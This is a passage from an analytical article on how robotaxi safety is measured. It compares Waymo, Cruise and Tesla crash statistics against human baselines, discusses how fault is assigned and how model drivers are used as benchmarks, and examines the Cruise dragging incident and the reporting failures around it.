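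Her later figures seem to have the same problem, and perhaps a second one. The human rate of 2.24 appears to count crashes, whereas a company's reports count its own crashed vehicles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the matching human rate would be about 4.0, close to Kusano and colleagues' 4.10. Correcting for each problem in turn gives:

| Human rate used | Per million miles | Waymo's 10 is |
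|---|---|---|
| As Land Line reports it | 2.24 | 4.5 times as high |
| Crashed vehicles instead of crashes | About 4.0 | 2.5 times as high |
| Crashed vehicles, with unreported crashes added | 9.4 | About the same |

Waymo's researchers are therefore right about the threshold. But the last row does not show that Waymo is safer either, and Cummings never relied on the crash rates alone. Land Line notes that the differences were not statistically significant. Cummings's summary was that Waymo's cars were "at best" on a par with ride-hail drivers, who have a high crash rate.

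*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise robotaxis with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. According to Kusano and colleagues, it found 15.5 crashes per million miles for the human drivers and 14.1 for Waymo, a difference of 9% based on fewer than a million Waymo miles. Cruise's rate was much higher than the human one. It is unclear how minor a crash had to be for ride-hail companies to leave it out, so the human and robotaxi rates may not count the same kinds of minor crashes.

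Cummings was more interested in why the crashes happened. In nearly half of them, another driver hit the automated car from behind, which she says is about twice the share for human-driven cars. She attributes many of these crashes to phantom braking, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there, and says companies are too quick to blame the driver behind.

The institute's data support the first claim. Two-vehicle crashes in which the other vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind made up 20% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers. But Waymo's cars were hit this way 40% less often per mile than cars driven by people. The share was higher because Waymo's rate for other types of crash was even further below the human rate.

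Phantom braking, in which a robotaxi stops for nothing, usually results in a light bump on city streets. The institute excluded light bumps from its comparison because people seldom report them, and counting only crashes with injuries or air bag deployments excludes them too. The methods that make the comparison with human drivers fair therefore discard much of the evidence of phantom braking, which worries Cummings, and a low rate of serious crashes does not show that the braking is good.

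### The RAVE checklist

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is an attempt to prevent disputes like this. It recommends matching crashes with the miles in which they could have occurred. Researchers from Waymo and the institute helped write it, and Waymo says it is on its way to becoming an international standard.

Reconciling the differences in crash reporting is one of its main recommendations. An analyst who followed it would not divide all of Waymo's reported contacts by its mileage and compare the result with police records. The checklist also recommends giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can represent very different improvements:

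| | Human drivers | ADS | Gain in miles per crash | Reduction in crashes per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 750,000 miles per crash | 1,000,000 miles per crash | 250,000 | 25% |
| Second comparison | 250,000 miles per crash | 500,000 miles per crash | 250,000 | 50% |

The checklist leaves some choices to the analyst. It calls for human drivers from a comparable area, but the analyst must still choose between San Francisco County and the whole urban area, and the human crash rate in one is more than double the rate in the other. The checklist also doesn't provide the true share of crashes that people leave unreported. Even a study that follows good practice can depend on an uncertain number, so it should show how the result changes with other plausible values.

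Matching also cannot produce a crash rate for companies that publish no mileage. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 police-reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, but could not tell whether that was high or low for the distance its cars drove. They want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving, and to replace the federal form's injury grades with the police scale. Waymo supports the institute's recommendations for fuller reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

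## Deciding who caused a crash

Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers usually count a crash whoever caused it. When a company discusses a particular crash, though, it often says that someone else was at fault, which can mean several different things. "Fault" combines five questions, and they have different answers even when a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and the driver behind runs into it:

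| Question | Answer for the plastic-bag crash |
|---|---|
| Who struck whom? | The driver behind struck the robotaxi |
| Who broke a rule? | The driver behind, if they followed too closely, and the robotaxi too, if local law forbids needless stops |
| Who contributed? | Both |
| Who was legally liable? | Usually the driver behind |
| Who could have avoided it? | Both |

Anyone who asks only about contact, as nuPlan's at-fault rule does, or only about liability will learn nothing about the braking.

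Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, describe road users' contributions without assigning blame. They call the road user who does something surprising the initiator, and the one who has to act to avoid a conflict the responder. "Surprising" means that a model of normal traffic would not have predicted the behaviour, whether or not the people involved felt surprised. The robotaxi that brakes for the bag is the initiator, and it would still be the initiator if it braked for a child, even though the law would then typically put all the blame on a tailgating driver behind it.

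In this framework, a contributing factor is anything without which the conflict would not have happened, even if it was not enough to cause the conflict by itself. The braking and the short gap both qualify, but so does the wind that blew the bag into the road. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that the list could be endless, so they keep only factors that an observer could see.

The roles can also change with how an analyst divides a chain of events. Suppose a van pulls out, a robotaxi brakes for it, and a third car hits the robotaxi. The robotaxi initiated the second conflict if the third driver had to respond only to it, but the van initiated both conflicts if its move forced the robotaxi and the third driver to respond.

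In practice, researchers often use evidence about one question, such as who broke a rule, to answer another, such as who started the conflict. Kusano and colleagues applied their roles to US police records of vehicles hitting people who were crossing the road. They counted the vehicle as the initiator only if the records showed that its driver had failed to yield. By this test, vehicles initiated 26% of the minor crashes but only 10% of the fatal ones. That difference may be real, or it may arise partly because pedestrians who died could not dispute the driver's account.

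Whether someone could have avoided the crash depends on details that none of the other answers contain. Suppose the robotaxi and the car behind are both travelling at 30 mph, 15 metres apart, and the driver behind brakes at 8 metres per second squared:

| Robotaxi's braking | Driver behind responds after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 1 second | Stops 1.6 metres short |
| 8 m/s² | 1.5 seconds | Hits the robotaxi at about 20 mph |
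| 4 m/s² | 1.5 seconds | Stops about 6 metres short |

The driver behind could have prevented the crash in the middle row by responding half a second sooner, and the robotaxi could have prevented it by braking half as hard.

### Comparing the ADS with a model driver

UN Regulation 157 requires, as a condition of approval, that an automated lane-keeping system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation identifies preventable collisions by simulating "a skilled and attentive human driver" in three types of scenario: another car cuts in, the car ahead moves aside to reveal an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes.

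The evaluator sets the speeds and the gap, decides when the danger becomes noticeable, and simulates the model driver's response from that moment. If the model driver avoids the collision, the ADS must avoid it too. In the regulation's original model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²).

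Suppose a car cuts in and the ADS vehicle is closing on it at 10 metres per second. The model driver closes 11.5 metres before braking starts, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres at full braking, so the collision is preventable if the gap is at least 21 metres. Changing only the delay before braking gives:

| Delay before braking | Gap needed | ADS that crashes after an 18-metre cut-in |
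|---|---|---|
| 0.65 seconds | 16 metres | Fails |
| 1.15 seconds (the regulation's model) | 21 metres | Passes |
| 1.65 seconds | 26 metres | Passes |

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) argues that an automated driving system should be judged only against a careful and competent driver, because an unsatisfactory system could pass if judged against a worse one. It also points out that people steer when braking alone is not enough. A system judged against a model driver that can only brake will therefore be excused for some crashes that a good driver would have avoided by steering.

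Even a competent human may be too lenient a standard for a machine that can react in 0.2 seconds. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), Regulation 157 states that an ADS can prevent only some of the collisions that a competent human cannot. That is surely true, but the test does not require the ADS to prevent those. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an estimate of how likely a skilled driver is to crash. This removes the sharp cutoff at 21 metres, but the estimate still depends on the choice of driver, and the paper leaves open whether its choice is appropriate.

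Waymo's model driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its response time varies with how quickly the danger develops, as *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the situation takes to change from normal to clearly dangerous. The values of a and b come from data on human drivers who were watching the road. With invented values of 0.3 seconds for a and 0.8 for b, NIEON responds in 0.7 seconds to a danger that develops over half a second, and in 1.9 seconds to one that develops over two seconds. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering a, which is similar to choosing a quicker group of drivers.

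Waymo runs its ADS and the NIEON model driver through the same simulated conflicts and compares how often each collides and how often each causes an injury. In reconstructions of fatal crashes that Waymo published in 2022, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the ADS avoided 75%. A model driver that reacted somewhat faster could have matched the ADS. The test covers only conflicts that someone else initiates, so it cannot show whether a robotaxi brakes unnecessarily, for example for a plastic bag.

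*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) shows how much the choice of benchmark driver matters. It describes a simulated driver built to reproduce how people respond to a possible collision. When the researchers removed the random error from the simulated driver's predictions about the other vehicle, it avoided every simulated collision, which real drivers did not. An ADS as good as a careful person would pass against the realistic version but could fail against the version without random error.

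A model driver that takes over when the conflict begins also starts at the ADS's speed. In the Santa Monica school crash, the Waymo car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo says a human could not have stopped that quickly, according to *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of crash reports by the newsletter Understanding AI. But the crash happened 40 feet outside a school zone with a 15 mph limit. At 15 mph, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached the child. The ADS could therefore have responded better than an attentive human and still have approached too fast.

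### Liability claims

Insurance offers a judgement about responsibility that does not come from the company alone. A liability claim asks one party, or its insurer, to pay for someone else's damage or injury. Waymo (2024) used such claims as "a proxy for at-fault collisions" in a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles. These are the results for Waymo's 25.3 million driverless miles:

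| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Reduction compared with the newest human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, but two injury claims are too few to measure the reduction precisely. If the expected number of injury claims is right, the true reduction could be from about 72% to 99%. NBC Bay Area reported that some traffic safety experts have cautioned against definitive comparisons based on so few miles.

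The claims study is also becoming dated. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a paper on pricing insurance for automated vehicles, still relied on it in June 2026. By then Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles. The study covered less than a tenth of that driving and none of Waymo's newest cities.

A claim is only an allegation of liability. The insurer may reject it, agree that both drivers share the blame, or pay a small sum to avoid going to court. A claim for a dented bumper may settle within weeks, but an injury claim can take years, and some people file months after the crash. A fast-growing fleet has driven many of its miles recently, so some of its claims may not yet be filed or settled, and an analyst has to compare them with claims of the same age against human drivers.

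A company's resources can raise or lower the number of claims against it. People may be quicker to claim against a large company than against another driver, but video recorded by a robotaxi may discourage weak claims.

Insurance claims are least useful for behaviour for which somebody else is legally at fault. If a fleet's cars brake for plastic bags and other drivers hit them from behind ten times, most of the claims will go to those drivers' insurers, and the fleet's own record could stay clean. A driver who swerves round a badly stopped robotaxi and hits a third car may not think of claiming against the robotaxi, and a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may cause no claim.

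### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023 was the second vehicle to hit her. A Nissan with a human driver had thrown her into its path, and the robotaxi came to a stop before the dragging began. All this took less than 12 seconds. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the timeline from an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy:

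| Time from Cruise's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 seconds | The pedestrian enters the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 seconds | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 seconds | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 seconds | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds | The Cruise car stops | 0 |
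| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 seconds | It stops for good | 0 |

The police cited both the Nissan driver, whom they judged "most at fault", and the pedestrian, who had crossed against the signal. Koopman adds that the Cruise car may also have broken a rule. California requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crossing, but the car more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane.

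Whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian depends on when a good driver would have responded. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. But it found that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented the collision. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, avoiding her would have required constant braking of about 6.9 metres per second squared.

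The model driver in UN Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds to start braking. A driver who reacts only when the pedestrian enters the lane would therefore hit her at full speed, but one who reacts when the Nissan hits her would need to brake at only about 2.2 metres per second squared to avoid her. Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved, and it listed the autonomous car's failure to anticipate her movement as a contributing factor.

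The dragging is much easier to judge. The Cruise car's software had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and began to pull the car over, as it was designed to do after some crashes. Exponent said an alert human would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Although the Nissan driver created the emergency, the Cruise car's software alone was responsible for moving the car again.

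#### Where the event ended

Early news stories left out the Nissan and blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash. Cruise concentrated on correcting this mistake, and its own account then ended too early. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes several versions of the video in an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator:

| Video | What it shows | Audience |
|---|---|---|
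| 4 seconds | The Nissan's impact | Apparently nobody outside Cruise |
| 21 seconds, slowed down | Events until just before the Cruise car's impact | Journalists |
| 45 seconds | All three stages | NHTSA and other officials, though connection problems spoiled some showings |

Someone watching the shortest version of the video would see a hit-and-run by a human driver. Only the longest version shows what the Cruise car did after it first stopped.

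More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself", so nobody mentioned the dragging when the video failed to play properly for NHTSA. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1.40 pm. Less than an hour later it filed its first SGO crash report, which left out the dragging.

The SGO form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but some Cruise employees thought the narrative covered only the collision. Like the first report, the company's ten-day update left out that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward. Cruise did not add this until its report of 3 November. It also decided that it did not have to file California's collision form, because the car was operating under a deployment permit rather than a testing permit.

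The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles to correct how they behaved after a collision, as NHTSA recorded when it closed its investigation. NHTSA separately fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

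Quinn Emanuel's report found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that the firm's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report left out GM's internal discussions. Ten months after the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise was penalised for its false written account even though regulators already had the full video when they received it.

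### Counting crashes regardless of fault

Waymo counts crashes "regardless of who was at fault" when it compares itself with human drivers. One reason is that good drivers also avoid crashes that other people start. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles and start two of them. An ADS that never starts a crash, but is no better at avoiding other people's mistakes, will still have two, a reduction of 50%. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes. If human drivers start about half of theirs, Waymo's cars must also be having fewer of the crashes that others start, or less harmful ones. A count of only the ADS's own mistakes would leave out this benefit.

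Companies write the narratives of their own vehicles' crashes, so counting every crash, regardless of fault, also prevents them from improving their records by blaming others. Records of human drivers' crashes often contain too little detail to apply the same test of fault to human drivers and autonomous vehicles.

The argument against counting every crash, whoever caused it, is that some crashes reveal nothing about the ADS. In April 2025 a pickup truck came loose while under tow in Los Angeles and rolled back into a Waymo car waiting at a traffic light. Counting such crashes adds noise to the crash rate and can make a fleet look worse because the drivers around it are worse. It also wastes the time of engineers looking for faults in the software.

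Understanding AI tried to separate these cases by reading Waymo's reports of every driverless crash that caused an injury or deployed an air bag. The first of the two reviews in this table is Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*:

| Reviewers' classification | February to August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind | 26 | 48 |
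| Someone else hit it in another way | 11 | 24 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo car | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear responsibility | 4 | 4 |
| No driving error, such as a lost wheel | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 78 |

The reviews strongly suggest that other drivers' mistakes caused most of Waymo's serious crashes. But the reviewers relied mainly on Waymo's own accounts, and their categories depend partly on who struck whom. Waymo cars may therefore have contributed to crashes other than the four mixed cases in the second review.

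The clearest omission is a crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car. In October 2025, a routing error sent the car onto a motorway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles passed it safely, but more than two minutes after it stopped, an SUV trying to pass collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The SUV's driver may well have been liable, but Understanding AI itself treats the stop as one of Waymo's most serious mistakes.

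The second review also describes two rear-end crashes that may have followed phantom braking, and one in which a Waymo car had stopped in a "no stopping" zone. Adding these and the motorway crash to the four mixed cases gives about eight of 78, or 10%, which is twice the number in the reviewers' category. Smith told the newsletter that one could judge the stopped cars by asking whether the place was lawful, or whether a taxi would have stopped there. A taxi may stop illegally for a moment to let someone out, so a stop could be unlawful but still acceptable by the taxi standard.

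One of the mixed cases is almost the reverse of the Cruise crash. A teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo car, which braked but ran over his foot at 4 mph. The car then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. The teenager arguably caused the first contact, but he didn't control how long the car stayed there. As with Cruise, a single verdict on who caused the crash would leave out the car's worst decision.

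Fault-based counts also cannot be fairly compared with overall human crash rates, which include crashes that other people caused. Waymo probably drove at least 100 million miles during the second review, so eight crashes would be 0.08 per million miles. Comparing that with the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would wrongly suggest a 98% reduction. For a fair comparison, reviewers would need to judge fault in human crashes the same way, preferably without knowing which vehicle was automated.

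## Counting the same incident under different definitions

Companies that publish safety figures usually avoid arguments about fault by counting outcomes, such as injuries and air bag deployments. Waymo and Tesla publish the most, but they count different outcomes over different kinds of miles and compare themselves with different groups of drivers. Other robotaxi companies release little or no mileage data, according to Teoh and colleagues.

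### What Waymo and Tesla count

Waymo counts the crashes in its SGO reports but excludes those in which nothing touched the Waymo car and those in which it was parked in a valid space. Police records do not list untouched or parked cars as crashed vehicles, so these exclusions make the comparison with human drivers fairer. But they also exclude crashes like the one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where two other vehicles collided as one tried to pass a stopped Waymo car.

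Tesla has separate figures for its robotaxis and for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which a driver has to watch. For FSD it counts major and minor collisions. A collision is major if an air bag or another irreversible restraint deploys, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence it assembled for European approval, gives "near-deploy" events, impacts that come close to setting off the restraints, as an example of low-severity collisions.

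Tesla published its first safety report on the robotaxis on 22 October 2026. All details here come from DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news summary in Chinese.

| | Waymo | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcomes | Any reported injury, air bag deployment in any vehicle, serious injury or death | Major and minor collisions | Injury, air bag deployment, collision with a pedestrian or cyclist |
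| Time after the system switches off | 30 seconds, under the SGO | 5 seconds | Not in the summary |
| Miles | 271.3 million without a human driver, to June 2026 | About 4.4 billion with FSD on, in early 2026 | 3.1 million, to 18 October 2026 |
| Human comparison | Drivers on surface streets in the same cities, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | Manually driven Teslas, and a US average | Drivers over the same distance, from police data |

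The FSD mileage comes from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, which reports 830 major collisions over that distance, or one every 5.3 million miles.

### One fleet under both companies' rules

Waymo also publishes a narrower count, of air bags that deploy in its own cars. This makes it possible to apply something close to Tesla's rule to Waymo's driving:

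| What the comparison counts | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Human rate compared with Waymo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air bag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | About 5.5 times as high |
| Air bag in the company's or driver's own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | About 20 times as high |
| Air bag in Waymo's own car, against Tesla's US average | 0.05 | 1.98 | About 40 times as high |

The last row uses the US average that Villpress quotes, one major collision every 505,000 miles. It shows that the same driving can look seven times better under a different rule. It isn't a serious estimate of Waymo's safety, because the average covers the whole country and Waymo drives in a few cities.

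The table also suggests a problem with Tesla's US average. City streets have more crashes per mile than motorways, so the human rate should be higher in the second row than in the third, but it is about half the third-row rate.

### Tesla's US average

Tesla says it calculates the average number of miles per major collision by dividing all miles driven in the United States by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. A car with only a dented door therefore counts as having had a major collision if the other car needed a tow, whereas a Tesla counts only if its restraints deploy.

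Senators Markey and Blumenthal criticised this mismatch in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), noting that Tesla could have used the separate category for air bag deployments in federal data. Reuters reported, in an investigation reposted by MEXC, that Tesla had claimed its cars went ten times as far between crashes with driver assistance on as the average driver did. The figure fell to about three times when Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, counted air bag crashes for both groups.

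The tow-away baseline makes the human rate about 3.3 times too high for this purpose. In November 2025, Tesla claimed that FSD had seven times fewer major collisions. Correcting for this would reduce that to about two times fewer. Benedetti warned that even the corrected figure does not measure how much safer FSD is, because Tesla's method has other flaws.

The error also carries over to minor collisions, for which Tesla has no direct national count. It estimates one:

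US minor rate = US major rate × (minor rate of manual Teslas / major rate of manual Teslas)

If the US rate for major collisions is three times too high, so is the rate for minor ones. Tesla's claim about minor collisions therefore doesn't independently support its claim about major ones.

Tesla defends its choice by saying that the main alternative, a federal sample of police-reported crashes, consists mostly of crashes that only damaged property. That is a good reason not to use the whole sample, but it doesn't rule out using just the air bag crashes in it. Tesla also says that its assumptions could raise or lower the average, and that the most direct comparison is with manually driven Teslas.

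Tesla reports that, depending on the type of road, Teslas using FSD have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. That is a reduction by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, so most of the sevenfold claim came from the choice of human baseline.

Even this comparison does not isolate the software's effect. An attentive driver may prevent some crashes that FSD would otherwise have caused, and drivers choose when to switch it on. Tesla acknowledges that it does not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and describes the results as "observational associations". It does separate the results by road type, which matters because 63% of FSD miles in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. If major collisions were twice as common per mile off the highway, the difference in road mix alone would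 make FSD's overall rate 11% lower than the manual rate.

The senators also objected that the US average covers cars much older than the typical Tesla, while newer cars from many manufacturers have safety features that make crashes rarer and less severe. Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features largely avoids this problem. They also objected to the five-second window, which is much shorter than the SGO's 30 seconds. Outsiders cannot tell how many crashes happen between five and 30 seconds after FSD is switched off. Finally, they pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. This can also happen in manually driven Teslas, so it should distort the comparison with them less than the comparison with the US average.

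Koopman writes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that "we can conclude nothing useful" from Tesla's claims. That is fair for the comparison with the US average but too harsh for the comparison between Teslas, which at least counts the same outcome on both sides. But the results are still changing. EVwire reports that the claimed advantage in Europe fell from 5.2 times to 4.1 as the distance driven grew from 65 to 102 million kilometres.

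Bloomberg asked whether robotaxis are safer than people and concluded, "We don't know". Waymo accepts that no perfect comparison exists, but says records of human drivers' crashes are probably less complete than its own, which would make its advantage larger than it appears. It compares itself with all drivers, including drunk ones, because it wants to measure its effect on the status quo and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether Waymo meets a standard like Britain's "careful and competent" driver.

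### Tesla's robotaxis

Critics of Tesla have made some of the same mistakes in the other direction. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles after Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin, almost all of them miles with a safety monitor aboard. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compared the 14 with three human yardsticks. The last row of this table adds a fourth, from national figures that Waymo quotes:

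| Human yardstick | Miles per crash | Expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's own figure, including minor collisions | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4 times as many |
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 1.6 | 9 times as many |
| All crashes, including unreported ones | 200,000 | 4 | 3.5 times as many |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 304,000 | 2.6 | 5 times as many |

Like Cummings's figures for Waymo, the ninefold figure appears to leave out unreported human crashes and to count a two-car human crash once instead of twice. The fourfold figure seems to compare different kinds of incident, though it looks fairer because it uses Tesla's own data. Tesla's minor collisions appear to be impacts strong enough for the restraint system to register, while the SGO also covers scrapes.

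The benchmark that includes unreported crashes is the closest match, but it covers the whole country. Crash rates in dense cities can be twice as high, which would cut the ratio from 3.5 to less than 2. Tesla's early robotaxis probably crashed more often than human drivers, but these figures are not enough to tell how much more often.

In July 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" safety incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The head of its AI software said that in the incidents Tesla had reported, others had hit its stationary cars. "Notable" has no public definition, so nobody else can repeat the count.

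The October report is more specific. According to DoNews, there were no injuries and no air bag deployments in 3.1 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have nine injury crashes and four crashes with air bag deployments. A fleet with the human air bag rate would have only about a 2% chance of no deployments over that distance, so the result would be fairly strong evidence in Tesla's favour.

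*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article, uses federal crash reports to reach a different count. It lists 24 crashes of driverless Teslas from May to September 2026, including one that put somebody in hospital, which conflicts with Tesla's claim of no injuries. Tesla may have excluded that crash because it disputes the injury or because of how it defines its fleet, but neither account establishes the reason. One injury crash where nine were expected would still be a large reduction.

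Motorhead also found five robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since Tesla began removing safety monitors in January. Tesla reported all five with its automated system "verified engaged", although by SAE's definitions a person was driving at impact. But in four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself, so excluding those crashes from the count would hide why somebody had to take over.

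The crash rate depends just as much on which miles are counted. Motorhead reports that the driverless fleet had driven nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, so its 24 crashes come to about 12 per million miles. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that these may include supervised driving. They probably do, since the fleet would otherwise have had to drive about 7 million miles in six weeks. Dividing the same 24 crashes by 10 million miles would cut the rate to a fifth, 2.4 per million, without any change in the driving.

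### The plastic-bag crash under nine rules

The invented crash is a light bump from behind on a street with a 30 mph limit, with $600 of damage, no injuries and a tow because a sensor needs recalibrating. The verdicts are:

| Rule | With the tow | Without the tow | Reason | Needs judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGO before June 2025 | Counts | Counts | Any damage was enough, and a tow only brought the deadline forward | No |
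| SGO now | Counts if the bump led to the tow | Does not count | The robotaxi was hit, and the damage is below $1,000 | Yes, with the tow |
| Institute's "reasonable person" test | Probably does not count | Probably does not count | It was a light bump, and the test disregards costly sensors | Yes |
| Jang, any vehicle's tow | Counts | Does not count | A tow is enough | No |
| Jang, only the other vehicle's tow | Does not count | Does not count | The truck took only the robotaxi | No |
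| Jang, no tows | Does not count | Does not count | There was no visible injury or air bag deployment | No |
| TRL's collision levels | Level 2 or 3 | Level 2 or 3 | It is Level 3 if somebody reports it to the police | No, but a fact is missing |
| California's braking report | Does not count | Does not count | The speed limit is below 35 mph | No |
| Air bag count | Does not count | Does not count | No air bag deployed | No |

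With the tow, the crash counts under four of the nine rules, assuming the bump knocked the sensor out of alignment. Without the tow, it counts under two. The unnecessary braking is not the reason it counts under any of these rules.

California might instead record the incident as an immobilisation. The stop fits the state's definition if the robotaxi was stuck in an active travel lane until the tow truck arrived. The data would then show a stranded car, but not the braking that caused the incident.

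Bumps like this make up a large share of the crashes companies report. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the Waymo crashes reported under the SGO changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Counting only crashes in which an air bag deployed leaves out nearly all of these, whoever caused them.

Suppose instead that the driver behind complains of a sore neck but drives home. The crash would enter Waymo's any-injury count, which includes alleged minor injuries. The institute would probably still leave it out, and Jang's severity groups would not count the complaint because there is no visible injury. The crash would rise to Level 4 on TRL's scale only if the police had a report. Without the tow, Waymo would not have to report the crash at all.

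### Why the verdicts differ, and what would help

Some of the disagreement comes from wording. The current SGO counts a tow only if it results from the crash, while Jang's widest group counts tows for any reason. A form with standard damage codes could separate cosmetic damage, sensor damage and damage that would stop a person from driving the car away, and another code could give the reason for a tow. Analysts could then leave out recalibration tows without guessing from the narrative, though they could not tell from the codes whether the car should have braked.

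Other disagreements come from missing facts. The TRL level depends on whether anyone called the police, and companies often leave that out of their narratives. Jang found 512 crashes in which a separate field listed a police agency. The language model, which was given only the narratives, labelled 240 of these crashes as not police-reportable, and 237 of those 240 narratives didn't mention the police.

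Shared raw data would fix much of this. Waymo already publishes a list of its federal report numbers and the outcomes it assigned to each, so anyone can check its count against the reports. The senators say Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts its crash details. For the plastic-bag crash, the most useful records would be the speed log, the video, the repair bill and the reason for the tow. Two people could still watch the same video and disagree about whether a competent driver would have braked.

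More data will not remove that difference in judgement. Speeding is a similar case. Tesla examined 708 samples of European driving in which FSD exceeded the speed limit it had detected, and reports that in 98% of high-speed cases the car went no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. If the detected limits were correct, a count of traffic violations would include all 708 samples, but Tesla treats nearly all of this driving as appropriate.

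Having two people code each event independently would at least show how much a result depends on judgement, as long as the study publishes how often they agreed. The raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose two coders each label 20 of 100 crashes as police-reportable, and they agree on 90 of the 100. If they had chosen at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

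kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A high kappa does not show that the labels are right, because both coders may have read the company's same one-sided account.

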